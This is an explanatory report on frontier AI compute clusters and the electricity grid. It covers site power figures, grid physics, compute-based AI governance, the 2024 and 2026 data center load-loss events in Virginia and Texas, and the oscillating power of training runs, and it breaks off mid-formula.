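# Frontier AI Compute Clusters, Grid Reliability and AI Governance

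## What is a frontier compute cluster, and how does the grid that feeds it work?

A frontier compute cluster is a group of AI chips, on one site or several linked sites, large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models. The largest now draw as much electricity as a city. Grid regulators care about them because a customer this large can disturb everyone else's supply when it disconnects or changes its demand abruptly. People who work on AI governance care about them because governments can track a building that uses a gigawatt more easily than the code and data that make up most of what goes into an AI model.

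### How large the sites are

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its figures for the five largest in late 2026 are these:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Computing capacity (thousands of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818 |
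| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Abilene has more computing capacity than New Carlisle with a fifth less power, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Megawatts are therefore only a rough guide to computing capacity.

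For scale, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW, and San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a traditional data center uses 10 to 25 MW. All 99 sites in Epoch AI's database could together draw 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

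These numbers describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of it. The 20.4 GW total includes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50%, but the figures in the table don't. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives Abilene's expected peak as 1.2 GW, equal to the demand of 313,000 homes, which is consistent with the table once overheads are added. Epoch AI expects about four in five of the single-site estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two sites is uncertain. On November 6, Epoch AI still estimated Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle.

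Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. How far this growth will go is less clear. In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, anticipated using a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, if the United States removed obstacles to building. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits, so it had a reason to estimate high. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of computing equipment in 2028, well short of 5 GW. But Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and developers are asking for more power. A trade-press item, Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), reports a request for up to 6 GW at a campus that SpaceX has proposed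 in Arizona.

### Training, inference and the AI share of the load

Training, the process that produces a model, splits one job across thousands of chips. Each chip processes its own portion of the data, then all of them exchange results before the next step begins. A run can last for months, and the chips are in use for most of it. Because the chips exchange results constantly, developers place them close together, which concentrates electricity demand in a few places.

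Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Demand depends on when users send requests, so operators install enough chips for the busiest hour and leave many idle at other times. Anthropic adds that many uses work better when the data center is near the customer, which favors smaller sites in more places.

The split of power between training and inference is uncertain. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20% by 2030. They put the average utilization of training servers at 80% of maximum computing intensity, and that of inference servers at 20% by 2030. Their previous edition assumed 40% for inference, but they lowered the figure after industry experts told them it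 was too high, and they acknowledge that verifiable data are lacking. Outsiders also cannot classify whole sites as training or inference, because a single campus may run many jobs at once for several companies.

Only part of data center load comes from AI, which complicates everything that follows. A utility meters the whole building and doesn't measure what the servers inside are doing. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Only 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers then installed had AI chips, though each of those uses far more power than an ordinary server. They expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, within a range of 521 to 843, with AI servers accounting for 55% of the total.

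The IEA reports that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, about 70 TWh (17%) more than in 2024, while consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50%. If other sites' use did not fall, AI-focused sites accounted for at most the whole 70 TWh increase, so they used at most about 211 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. A statistic about "data centers" from 2025 or earlier therefore mostly describes ordinary cloud computing, storage and web services, and evidence about how data centers behave on the grid applies to frontier clusters only where the equipment is alike.

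### How the grid works

Power is the rate at which electrical energy flows, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1,000 MW for an hour uses 1,000 megawatt-hours, and 192 TWh over a year comes to an average draw of about 22 GW. Grid planners most need to know how much customers might draw at once, which annual totals don't show. Smith and colleagues project that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. They calculate that this would require 148 GW of grid connections, because sites typically use only about half of the capacity they request.

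The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match load from moment to moment. Frequency shows whether it does. The heavy generators in gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants spin in step with one another, and in North America their speed keeps the alternating current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). When load exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down. When a large load disappears, they speed up. In the first instant the rate of change is roughly

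rate of change of frequency = 60 × imbalance ÷ (2 × H × S)

where S is the total capacity of the machines running and H, usually a few seconds, measures how much energy they hold in their rotation. Take a grid with 60,000 MW of machines running and an H of 4 seconds. If a 1,200 MW cluster suddenly drops off, frequency starts to climb by 0.15 hertz per second; on a grid ten times as large, by a tenth of that. The size of the grid matters a good deal here, because Texas runs its own, separate in frequency from the much larger one that covers the eastern half of the continent.

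Within seconds of a change in frequency, controls at power plants raise or lower output to stop it. If frequency still falls to about 59.5 hertz (slightly lower in Texas), automatic switches cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. Frequency that rises too high is also dangerous, because power plants disconnect to protect their machinery.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires, varies from place to place depending on nearby plants, lines and loads, while frequency is practically the same across an interconnected grid. Engineers express voltage per unit, as a fraction of its normal value, to compare equipment built for different levels. A 230-kilovolt line running at 207 kilovolts is at 0.9 per unit, and so is a 480-volt circuit at 432 volts. Voltage tends to sag when load is heavy and rise when load drops.

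The most common cause of a sudden voltage dip is a fault, which is a short circuit that occurs, for example, when lightning strikes a line or a branch falls across it. Current rushes into the fault, and voltage collapses near it and sags for many miles around. Protective relays detect the abnormal current and signal circuit breakers at both ends of the line to open. On the high-voltage network, this usually takes about a tenth of a second or less. Because most faults are brief, the breakers often close again automatically soon afterward. If the fault is still there, voltage dips a second time and the breakers reopen. Customers nearby may therefore have several dips within a minute or so, even though the protection has worked as designed.

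Transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines deliver it at lower voltage to local homes and shops. An ordinary office connects to the distribution system, but a cluster of several hundred megawatts has to connect to the transmission system, where its behavior directly affects a whole region.

### From the substation to the chip

Power enters a large site through a substation, where transformers lower the transmission voltage to a few tens of kilovolts. Cables carry it to the buildings, where further transformers reduce it to a few hundred volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), battery-backed equipment between the grid and the servers. Power supplies in the server racks then convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to around one volt. This layout is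 changing, and IEA analysts note a shift toward high-voltage direct current inside AI data centers.

The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) matters most for the grid. When the incoming voltage goes outside preset limits, the UPS switches the servers to batteries within milliseconds. The batteries last for minutes, and if grid power stays bad, backup generators, usually diesel, take over. The servers keep running, but the grid instantly loses their load, and a fault that makes many sites switch together can remove more than a gigawatt at once.

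Much of this equipment stands outdoors, so Epoch AI's researchers can recognize AI data centers from above by their cooling units, rows of generators and substations, as its *Methodology* explains. Even sites that start on their own gas turbines almost always connect to the grid eventually. Companies used to install enough generators to carry a site's full load, but the researchers find that the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer, and that some could not run at full capacity through a long outage.

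### Who runs and regulates the grid

Utilities own most of the local wires, and usually the substations and lines that connect a new customer. Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the power market across many utilities' territories. PJM, the largest in the United States, covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago, and ERCOT manages about 90% of Texas's electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the technical standards that keep the bulk power system stable and enforces them under FERC's supervision. State utility commissions regulate the rates and terms on which utilities serve retail customers, including data centers.

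None of these bodies was set up to supervise AI.

### Why compute became a target for AI oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the idea that governments could oversee AI through its hardware. Most later discussion starts from that paper, though it cites Tim Hwang as among the first to point to the role of computing power, in 2018.

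They begin from the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and one person's use takes nothing away from another's, so a government that wants to restrict them has little to hold on to. Chips are physical objects, and the most capable models need a great many of them. The authors then name four properties that make compute a workable point of intervention:

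- It is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialized chips in large data centers that consume a lot of power.
- It is excludable, meaning that someone can keep a user from getting chips, which is far harder to do with an algorithm or a finished model.
- It is quantifiable: an official can measure, report and verify how much of it a developer has.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits.

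The fourth property is the most likely to weaken over time. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site equipped entirely with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If the report is correct, a country cut off from the dominant suppliers can still build at this scale, and control over those suppliers matters less than it did in 2024. Sastry and colleagues had already listed evasion and the growth of separate supply chains among the limits of their approach, along with better algorithms that need less compute and small specialized models that are still dangerous. They also warn that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

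The argument discusses electricity under detectability, as a sign that a large data center exists. Treating the power supply as a means of control in its own right goes further, and whether it also has the other properties is a separate question.

The useful concept for that step is the chokepoint, an input or permission that an activity cannot easily do without and that an authority can observe, attach conditions to or cut off. By observing it, the authority can learn that a cluster exists, how large it is and who runs it. The authority can also make the input depend on some behavior, as when a utility refuses to connect a customer whose equipment fails a technical test. Finally, it can take the input away from a cluster that is already running.

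Sastry and colleagues use the slightly different categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the same as seeing. Allocation is broader than setting conditions because it includes steering chips toward projects a government favors. Enforcement can involve conditions as well as interruption.

Each use requires something different of the authority. Seeing a cluster requires information but no legal power over the site. Epoch AI, a private institute, has found sites that account for an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, although it often cannot establish who is using them. Conditions work only if the authority has legal grounds to impose them and the developer cannot easily avoid them. Interrupting a cluster requires more than the right to open a breaker, because the chips may keep running on batteries, generators or the site's own gas turbines.

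## What happens when gigawatts of data centers leave the grid at once?

On the morning of July 22, 2026, data centers in northern Virginia took about 3,800 MW of load off the grid in under two minutes. That is three times the computing load of Colossus 2, the largest AI site that Epoch AI tracks. A power line had failed, the utility's breakers had isolated it correctly, and the data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power without anyone asking them to disconnect.

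### The morning of July 22

The most detailed account comes from a PJM Operating Committee meeting two weeks later. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the grid operator's figures, and engineers from Dominion Energy, the utility that owns the line, presented their own. Dominion labels its findings preliminary and planned a formal root-cause analysis for September, so details may change.

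The 230-kilovolt line had two conductors side by side in each phase. At 7:56 one conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it at a tower. Dominion thinks the sleeve had overheated because the bolts of a connection had not been tightened to the right torque. The loose conductor caused a short circuit of 28,800 amperes between two phases. Breakers at both ends of the line opened within two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second.

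The breakers immediately reclosed automatically at 07:56:09 and reopened because the fault was still there. The breakers at one end of the line reclosed again at 07:56:25 and those at the other end at 07:56:30. They reclosed a last time at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, then locked open. Each reclosing caused another voltage dip. Dominion logged a load loss of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33 and a further loss of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40.

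Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM's power plants were now producing far more than its customers were using, and the surplus flowed into neighboring regions, raising net exports from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in thirty seconds. Operators ordered plants to reduce output and brought the region's imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes; the national standard allows thirty. The data centers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

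### Why voltage rises as well

Losing load also raises voltage nearby, and in Virginia that effect may have made the event bigger.

Current flowing along a line lowers the voltage at the far end. Where load is heavy, utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise voltage locally. If the load disconnects, the current falls and most of the voltage drop disappears, but the capacitors stay connected and keep raising the voltage. Engineers describe this in terms of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing work. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, capacitors and lightly loaded lines produce it, and a surplus raises voltage.

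Lowering the voltage requires disconnecting capacitors or connecting equipment that absorbs reactive power. On July 22, some capacitor banks tripped automatically on overvoltage, and Dominion's operators took further action. The log records three banks disconnecting between 07:57:40 and 07:58:14, and two reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, connecting over the next two minutes. Generators also absorbed reactive power, with 266 megavars at a plant near the lost load and 150 at one farther away.

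A UPS has an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one. According to PJM, the loss of the first 2,970 MW of load caused high voltage, which made another 1,099 MW disconnect. If so, this kind of event can escalate, because each block of load that disconnects makes conditions worse for the data centers still connected.

The timestamps leave some doubt about that explanation. The 1,099 MW left the grid ten seconds after the last reclosing attempt, so the final two voltage dips could have contributed. PJM's readings also show that system load had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the 1,099 MW loss. The two companies may have used different clocks or sampling intervals. Until someone reconciles the two records, the order of events within that minute will remain uncertain.

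Published totals differ because they come from the same two sets of instruments. PJM's "approximately 3,800 MW" is the 3,779 MW drop across its entire territory, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Dominion's 3,869 MW covers only its own zone, where load fell from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW from one minute to the next. Load elsewhere in PJM was also changing during that minute. Dominion's two logged losses add up to 4,069 MW, but some sites may have returned before others left, in which case that total overstates how much was off at any one time.

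According to Dominion, 22% of the load in its zone dropped off the grid. The lost load came from two clusters of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, whose highest recorded loads add up to 6,434 MW. The clusters peaked at different times, so their combined load was below that total, and they must have lost at least 60% of what they were drawing.

### Three dips in a minute

A UPS can carry servers through a short dip and return them to the grid almost immediately, so a short dip alone does not explain why so much load left the grid and stayed off. NERC had already identified the additional cause after an earlier event in the same area.

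At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, automatic reclosing turned one permanent fault into six within 82 seconds. Protection equipment cleared each fault properly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but each time voltage in the area fell to 25 to 40 percent of its nominal level. About 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centers, dropped off the grid, though utility equipment disconnected none of it.

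NERC's investigators then talked to the data centers' owners and found that how the load returned to the grid depended on the type of backup. Battery systems, whether large units of 2 to 5 MW or small ones in each server rack, pick up the load during a dip and normally return it once voltage recovers, so the grid loses it only briefly. In a diesel rotary UPS, a spinning flywheel carries the load until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

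The owners also described a control that accounts for most of the loss. It counts voltage disturbances and, after a set number within a set time, typically three within one minute, switches the site to backup power whether or not the grid has recovered. The site then stays on backup until a person reconnects it. Operators can add this control to battery systems that would otherwise return to grid power on their own. In 2024, about 1,260 MW dropped off at the third voltage dip and did not come back for hours.

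Setting the two events side by side, in seconds after the initial fault, shows how closely they match:

| Step | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate reclosing | 0.5 | within the same second |
| Next attempt, one end | 16 | 16 |
| Next attempt, other end | 21 | 21 |
| Last attempt, one end | 76 | 76 |
| Last attempt, other end | 82 | 81 |
| Main load loss | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |

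Both lines reclosed on nearly the same schedule, which produces three dips in sixteen seconds, well inside the one-minute window. The main loss in 2026 came just after the third and fourth dips. Dominion has not named the counting control as the cause, but the timing fits it well. NERC's review had advised utilities to consider this kind of load loss when they configure reclosing. Eighteen months later, a line in the middle of the world's densest group of data centers still reclosed on the old schedule.

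This bears on whether data centers or utilities should change their practices. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said of the data centers, "They should not disconnect from the grid", and called them too sensitive to voltage. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, rejects that diagnosis for 2024. Savalia blames a lack of coordination between the utility's protection scheme and the customer's, and asks utilities to publish their reclosing practice. Savalia works for a large data center operator and so has some interest in sharing the blame, but the 2024 evidence favors this view. Equipment that was merely too sensitive would have disconnected at the first dip, which was as deep as the later ones. Even so, the utility isn't necessarily the one that should adjust. Texas's ride-through proposal,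 as presented in Gravois's *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026), would bar data centers from disconnecting merely because their equipment has counted a certain number of dips.

The 2024 loss was also widely scattered. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data center connections on 25 to 30 substations. Each connection lost between 2 and 85 MW, which would not have worried a grid operator on its own.

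### February 2025 and the Texas events

Another loss in the Dominion zone, on February 17, 2025, was about 1,500 MW, according to PJM. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC counted this as one of two events in 2025 in which data centers dropped more than 1,000 MW, and that many others exceeded 100 MW. Similar losses have occurred in Ireland. A tally up to May 2025 by the CIGRE US National Committee (2025), part of an international association of grid engineers, includes three Irish events, the largest 321 MW.

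Texas has had more events, though most were smaller and involved different kinds of customers. The largest came on December 7, 2022. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) describes several faults in West Texas, one of which lasted 19 cycles, about a third of a second, because a breaker failed. Voltage was low for so long that equipment of every kind dropped out. Hundreds of customers lost a combined 1,560 MW of load, and frequency rose to 60.235 Hz. Ten large electronic loads accounted for only 162 MW of the loss, while 24 oil and gas facilities accounted for about 420 MW, so this should not be counted as a data center event.

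ERCOT's engineers then searched for events since November 2023 in which large electronic loads had dropped more than 100 MW after a fault. By May 2025 they had found 24, all at cryptocurrency mines. In the largest, four mines in Central Texas dropped 432 MW, two-thirds of their combined load. A single brief voltage dip was often enough to trigger these events, and sensitivity to voltage does seem to be the cause. But sites responded very differently to similar dips. On April 6, 2024, three mines in Far West Texas dropped their entire load when voltage fell to 0.80 per unit, while a fourth at the same voltage dropped about a quarter. Gravois suggests that protection inside the facilities, which ERCOT cannot see and has not modeled, may explain some of the variation.

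Other industries cause such events too. Eight of the 13 that ERCOT identified between 2020 and 2023 involved one industrial customer on the Gulf coast. But according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), large electronic loads often trip during faults that the grid clears in four to seven cycles, while other large customers typically stay connected.

### How fast frequency changes

The Eastern and Texas grids can be compared directly because they have lost nearly the same amount of load. When about 1,500 MW dropped off in Virginia in 2024, frequency on the Eastern grid rose to 60.047 Hz. When about 1,560 MW dropped off in Texas in 2022, frequency there rose to 60.235 Hz, five times as far above the normal 60 Hz.

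Much of the difference lies in the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, Ek, which is the H × S in the formula for how fast frequency changes. Written with Ek, for a lost load ΔP and a normal frequency f0, the formula is

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × Ek)

The 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed: speeding the machines up by 1% takes about 2% more energy.

ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018, updated 2024) reports that the kinetic energy stored in Texas's spinning generators (Ek) fell to a 2024 low of 130 gigawatt-seconds at 3 a.m. on March 29, when generation that adds no inertia, such as wind and solar, met 68% of demand. The record low is 109 gigawatt-seconds, from March 2021. The 2024 low is only about as much energy as Colossus 2's computing equipment can use in 105 seconds.

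*Inertia Estimation and Trend Analysis of the United States Power Grid Interconnections* (Dulal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the East's inertia by using the formula in reverse. It takes disturbances of known size from 2013 to 2023, measures how fast frequency moved in the first two or three seconds, and solves for inertia. It finds that the East has more inertia than Texas because it covers a larger area with more conventional plants and gets a smaller share of its power from wind and solar. Over the period, inertia fell by about 6% in the East and rose by about 16% in Texas. The Texas figures below are ERCOT's. The Eastern figure is an assumption, set at ten times the Texas low to show the scale of the difference.

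| Grid | Ek (gigawatt-seconds) | Initial rise after losing 3,800 MW (Hz per second) | Time to reach 60.4 Hz with no response (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, lowest of 2024 | 130 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Texas, record low | 109 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| East, assumed | 1,300 | 0.09 | 4.6 |

For the first row, 60 × 3,800 ÷ (2 × 130,000) = 0.88. The last column matters most because four and a half seconds gives power plant controls time to start reducing output, while half a second gives most of them very little. Real events are less severe than those in the table because plants and batteries respond and the load does not all disconnect at once. In Virginia, for example, Dominion logged the losses 67 seconds apart.

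### How much Texas can lose

ERCOT has set a limit on how much load the grid may lose at once. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a notice of June 26, 2026, gives the threshold for keeping frequency stable as 3,200 MW. The 2,600 MW figure that circulated in 2025 is now out of date. GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), a third-party account, mentions that earlier figure alongside the aim of keeping frequency below 60.4 Hz, and ERCOT (2025) used it in October 2025 to decide which locations to study.

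ERCOT's engineers based the original study on grid conditions at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, the worst they could find in past operating data. Inertia was moderate, but the grid had the least capacity available to reduce output, including 582 MW from batteries. The hours with the least inertia were not the worst because wind and solar output is usually high when inertia is low, and those plants can cut back quickly if frequency rises. The engineers then simulated the loss of large loads and assumed that none of the load came back.

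The original limit was cautious because many battery-backed sites do return within seconds, and because ERCOT's analysis left out generation and storage built after March 2024. ERCOT's engineers said in July 2025 that they would rerun the analysis with recent conditions. ERCOT gave no reason in its notice for the increase to 3,200 MW, but newer batteries are a plausible one.

Even the higher limit is below what Virginia lost in July 2026, and ERCOT's simulations show that Texas could lose more than that. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, modeled about 20 GW of large loads and applied a severe fault at 147 points on the network, one at a time. Cheng identified four groups of customers, two in West Texas and two in and around North Central Texas. Each group could drop between 5,438 and 5,957 MW after a single fault. The groups' approved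 capacities add up to 25 GW, more than the total modeled, so the groups overlap and their losses can't be added together.

Those results assume that every site draws its full approved power, which no group does yet. All four were using less than 3,200 MW when ERCOT issued its notice. ERCOT says it may impose operating constraints if a group's use approaches the limit.

By mid-2025, the largest data center or mining loss recorded in Texas was 432 MW, far below the 1,500 to 2,500 MW that an earlier ERCOT study had predicted could trip in West Texas alone. This is an obvious objection to simulations of this kind. ERCOT responds that the kind of fault it studied hadn't happened. The study assumed a short circuit on all three phases of a 345 kV line close to many large loads, while most of the recorded faults involved one phase. That is a fair answer, but it means the largest predictions remain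 untested. They depend on trip settings that owners report or ERCOT's engineers assume, and the mines at 0.80 per unit show how unpredictable a real site can be.

Huang (2026) reports in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* that transmission upgrades would be ineffective against most of the load-loss events ERCOT tested. A new reserve service that would pay plants or batteries to cut output very quickly would not work either. The remaining options are to limit how much vulnerable load operates in one area or to require the equipment to stay connected during grid disturbances.

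### How serious is this?

PJM reported no significant reliability impact from the July 2026 event, and its figures support this. Protection systems worked, power plants responded, and the imbalance was gone in nine minutes. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) quoted the head of a company with 1.4 million electrical sensors, who described flickering lights in northern Virginia and disturbances as far away as Chicago. NERC had reached a similar judgment about the 2024 event, when voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit and operators lowered it by removing capacitors. Texas RE, which oversees reliability in Texas, still described these problems as "faint signals" in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*.

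The reassuring reading looks right for frequency in the East for some time. A loss of 3,800 MW raised it less than a quarter of the way to 60.4 Hz. If the rise stayed proportional to the loss, reaching that level would take a loss of more than 16,000 MW, well over twice the combined peak of the Loudoun and Prince William clusters. The rise would not be exactly proportional, because, as Savalia points out, generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce output further. A loss at such a time would raise frequency more.

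Voltage is the more immediate danger because it depends on conditions within a few dozen miles, so the size of the Eastern grid doesn't help much. If PJM is right that high voltage caused the last 1,099 MW to disconnect, the July event had already begun to spread in this way.

The losses have also grown, from 1,500 MW in each of the first two events to 3,800 MW in the third. Three events are too few to establish a trend, but there is a clear reason to expect one. The sites respond to the same dip, often with the same settings, and as long as those settings stay the same, adding data centers to an area increases the load that one fault can remove. Savalia, who writes in a personal capacity, says that developers copied designs from one campus to the next, which made the sites likely to trip together. NERC also warned that thousands of megawatts reconnecting without coordination would cause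 another disturbance, although this didn't happen in either Virginia event.

The risk of losing large loads all at once already affects how Texas runs its grid, though no such disaster has happened there. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered the amount of power it lets flow across certain groups of lines, in case load behind them disappears and the flow suddenly jumps. Generators behind those lines have to produce less as a result.

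### Were AI training sites among them?

Nobody has said publicly whether AI training sites were part of the Virginia load losses. NERC identified the load lost in 2024 only as data centers, and neither PJM nor Dominion named the customers that left the grid in 2026.

The evidence suggests that the facilities that disconnected were mostly doing ordinary computing rather than frontier AI. Dominion says the two Virginia clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, which suggests cloud and web services, and none of the five largest AI sites is in Virginia. The largest single loss in 2024 was 85 MW, a small fraction of what a frontier cluster draws. However, one campus can have several connections, so a campus could have lost more than that, and some of the buildings may have run AI on a smaller scale. The 24 Texas events were all at cryptocurrency mines.

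There is no public evidence that a frontier training cluster has taken part in one of these events, but there is good reason to think that one could. A training site with a conventional UPS would transfer to batteries for the same reasons as a site running web servers, and it would remove far more load from the grid. The 3,800 MW loss in Virginia involved dozens of data centers. Three or four clusters the size of Colossus 2 would be enough to cause a loss that large if they were close together and had the same settings. Stargate Abilene, one of the five largest AI sites, is in West Texas, as are two of ERCOT's four vulnerable groups. ERCOT has not said which customers belong to them.

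## How do AI workloads make power demand swing, and do they degrade power quality?

A training cluster can disturb the grid even while it stays connected. Thousands of chips start and stop computing together, so the site's demand can rise and fall by tens of megawatts every few seconds throughout the training run.

### Why training power rises and falls

Because the chips in a training run exchange results at every step, the site's power follows the same cycle many thousands of times:

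1. Each chip calculates gradients, the numbers that specify how the model's parameters should change. Its arithmetic units are almost fully busy, and it draws close to its rated power.
2. While the chips exchange and average their gradients, the arithmetic units have little to do, and power can fall almost to the idle level.
3. Every chip applies the averaged update and starts computing again, and power jumps back up.

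During training, no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so all the chips' power draw falls and recovers at the same time. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, documents this pattern with production data. Programmers can have chips exchange some of their data while they compute, but most jobs still pause at the end of each step. Longer pauses occur at checkpoints, when the cluster saves the model to storage, and after failures, when the chips sit idle until the job restarts. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), overheating chips or congested links can also slow a run by tens of percent, without stopping it, for tens of seconds to hours.

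The size of the swing is roughly

swing = number of chips × (power while computing − power while waiting)

If 100,000 chips each draw 1,000 W while computing and 250 W while waiting, their demand swings by 75 MW. The number of chips and their computing power are realistic. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a production cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips whose engineers settled on a limit of 1,020 W per chip. The waiting power is in line with the idle floor of 20 to 25% of full power that Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) give for whole facilities in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. The racks in the production cluster need about 1,380 W per chip once processors, switches and losses are included, so 100,000 chips would mean a load of 138 MW, and the swing would be more than half of it. If computing takes two seconds and the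 exchange half a second, the cycle repeats every 2.5 seconds, a frequency of 0.4 Hz.

The size of the swing depends heavily on how far chip power falls during the exchange. If better overlap keeps the chips at 600 W, the swing shrinks to 40 MW. Chips also drift out of sync by a few milliseconds, which smooths very fast fluctuations but barely affects a 2.5-second cycle.

Power draw looks much steadier in some measured runs. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that power stayed level during training and fell quickly only at checkpoints. Slow metering may explain part of the difference. In the 83,000-chip cluster, the rack sensors average over one second and the logging software takes a reading every few seconds, which is too slow to show a half-second pause.

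### Why inference is smoother

Power traces from Mughees and colleagues show regular drops during training and irregular bursts during inference. Inference requests arrive at different times and require different amounts of work, so one chip's burst often coincides with another's lull.

A site's power varies far more when its chips rise and fall together than when they vary independently. Suppose the power of each of 100,000 chips varies around its average with a standard deviation of 300 W. The standard deviation of the site's power is 30 MW if the chips all move together, but 300 W × √100,000, or about 0.1 MW, if they move independently. Assuming full independence understates the variation, because a large model runs on a group of chips that work in step. With independent groups of 72 chips, the standard deviation is about 0.8 MW.

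What remains is the slow rise and fall of user demand over the day and week, which grid operators already know from other customers.

### Forced oscillation and resonance

Grids have natural frequencies at which generators in one region can swing against those in another, running a little ahead and then a little behind. After a disturbance, such a swing normally dies away. In a forced oscillation, a repeating push from outside keeps the swing going until the push stops. If the push repeats at a natural frequency, each push adds to the existing motion, and the oscillation grows far beyond what a single push would cause, an effect called resonance.

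For one natural frequency, the amplification is approximately

amplification = 1 ÷ √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]

where r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency, and ζ, the damping ratio, measures how quickly a swing dies away. With a damping ratio of 0.05, a push at exactly the natural frequency produces ten times the motion that a steady push of the same strength would. At half the natural frequency the factor is 1.3, and at twice it is 0.3. Timing therefore matters more than size.

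Choukse and colleagues list the frequency ranges that worry utilities. Below 1 Hz, whole regions joined by long lines swing against each other. From 1 to about 2.5 Hz, neighboring plants or units within one plant swing against each other. From about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the shafts of large turbines twist as their heavy sections turn slightly against one another.

Most of the power fluctuation in the measured training job, which ran on racks of Nvidia H100 chips, was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, across both of the lower ranges. Without smoothing, the job would exceed the limit in an example utility specification, which allows no more than 20% of the fluctuation energy to fall between 0.1 and 20 Hz. Other specifications limit how fast load may rise or fall, in megawatts per second, and how much it may change over short intervals.

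A real cycle also contains more than one frequency. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models training as a square wave, which alternates between a high and a low level. Mathematically, such a wave is a sum of smooth waves at its basic frequency and at multiples of it. If the swing is A and the chips spend a fraction D of the time at the high level, the nth wave has an amplitude of

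(2A ÷ πn) × |sin(πnD)|

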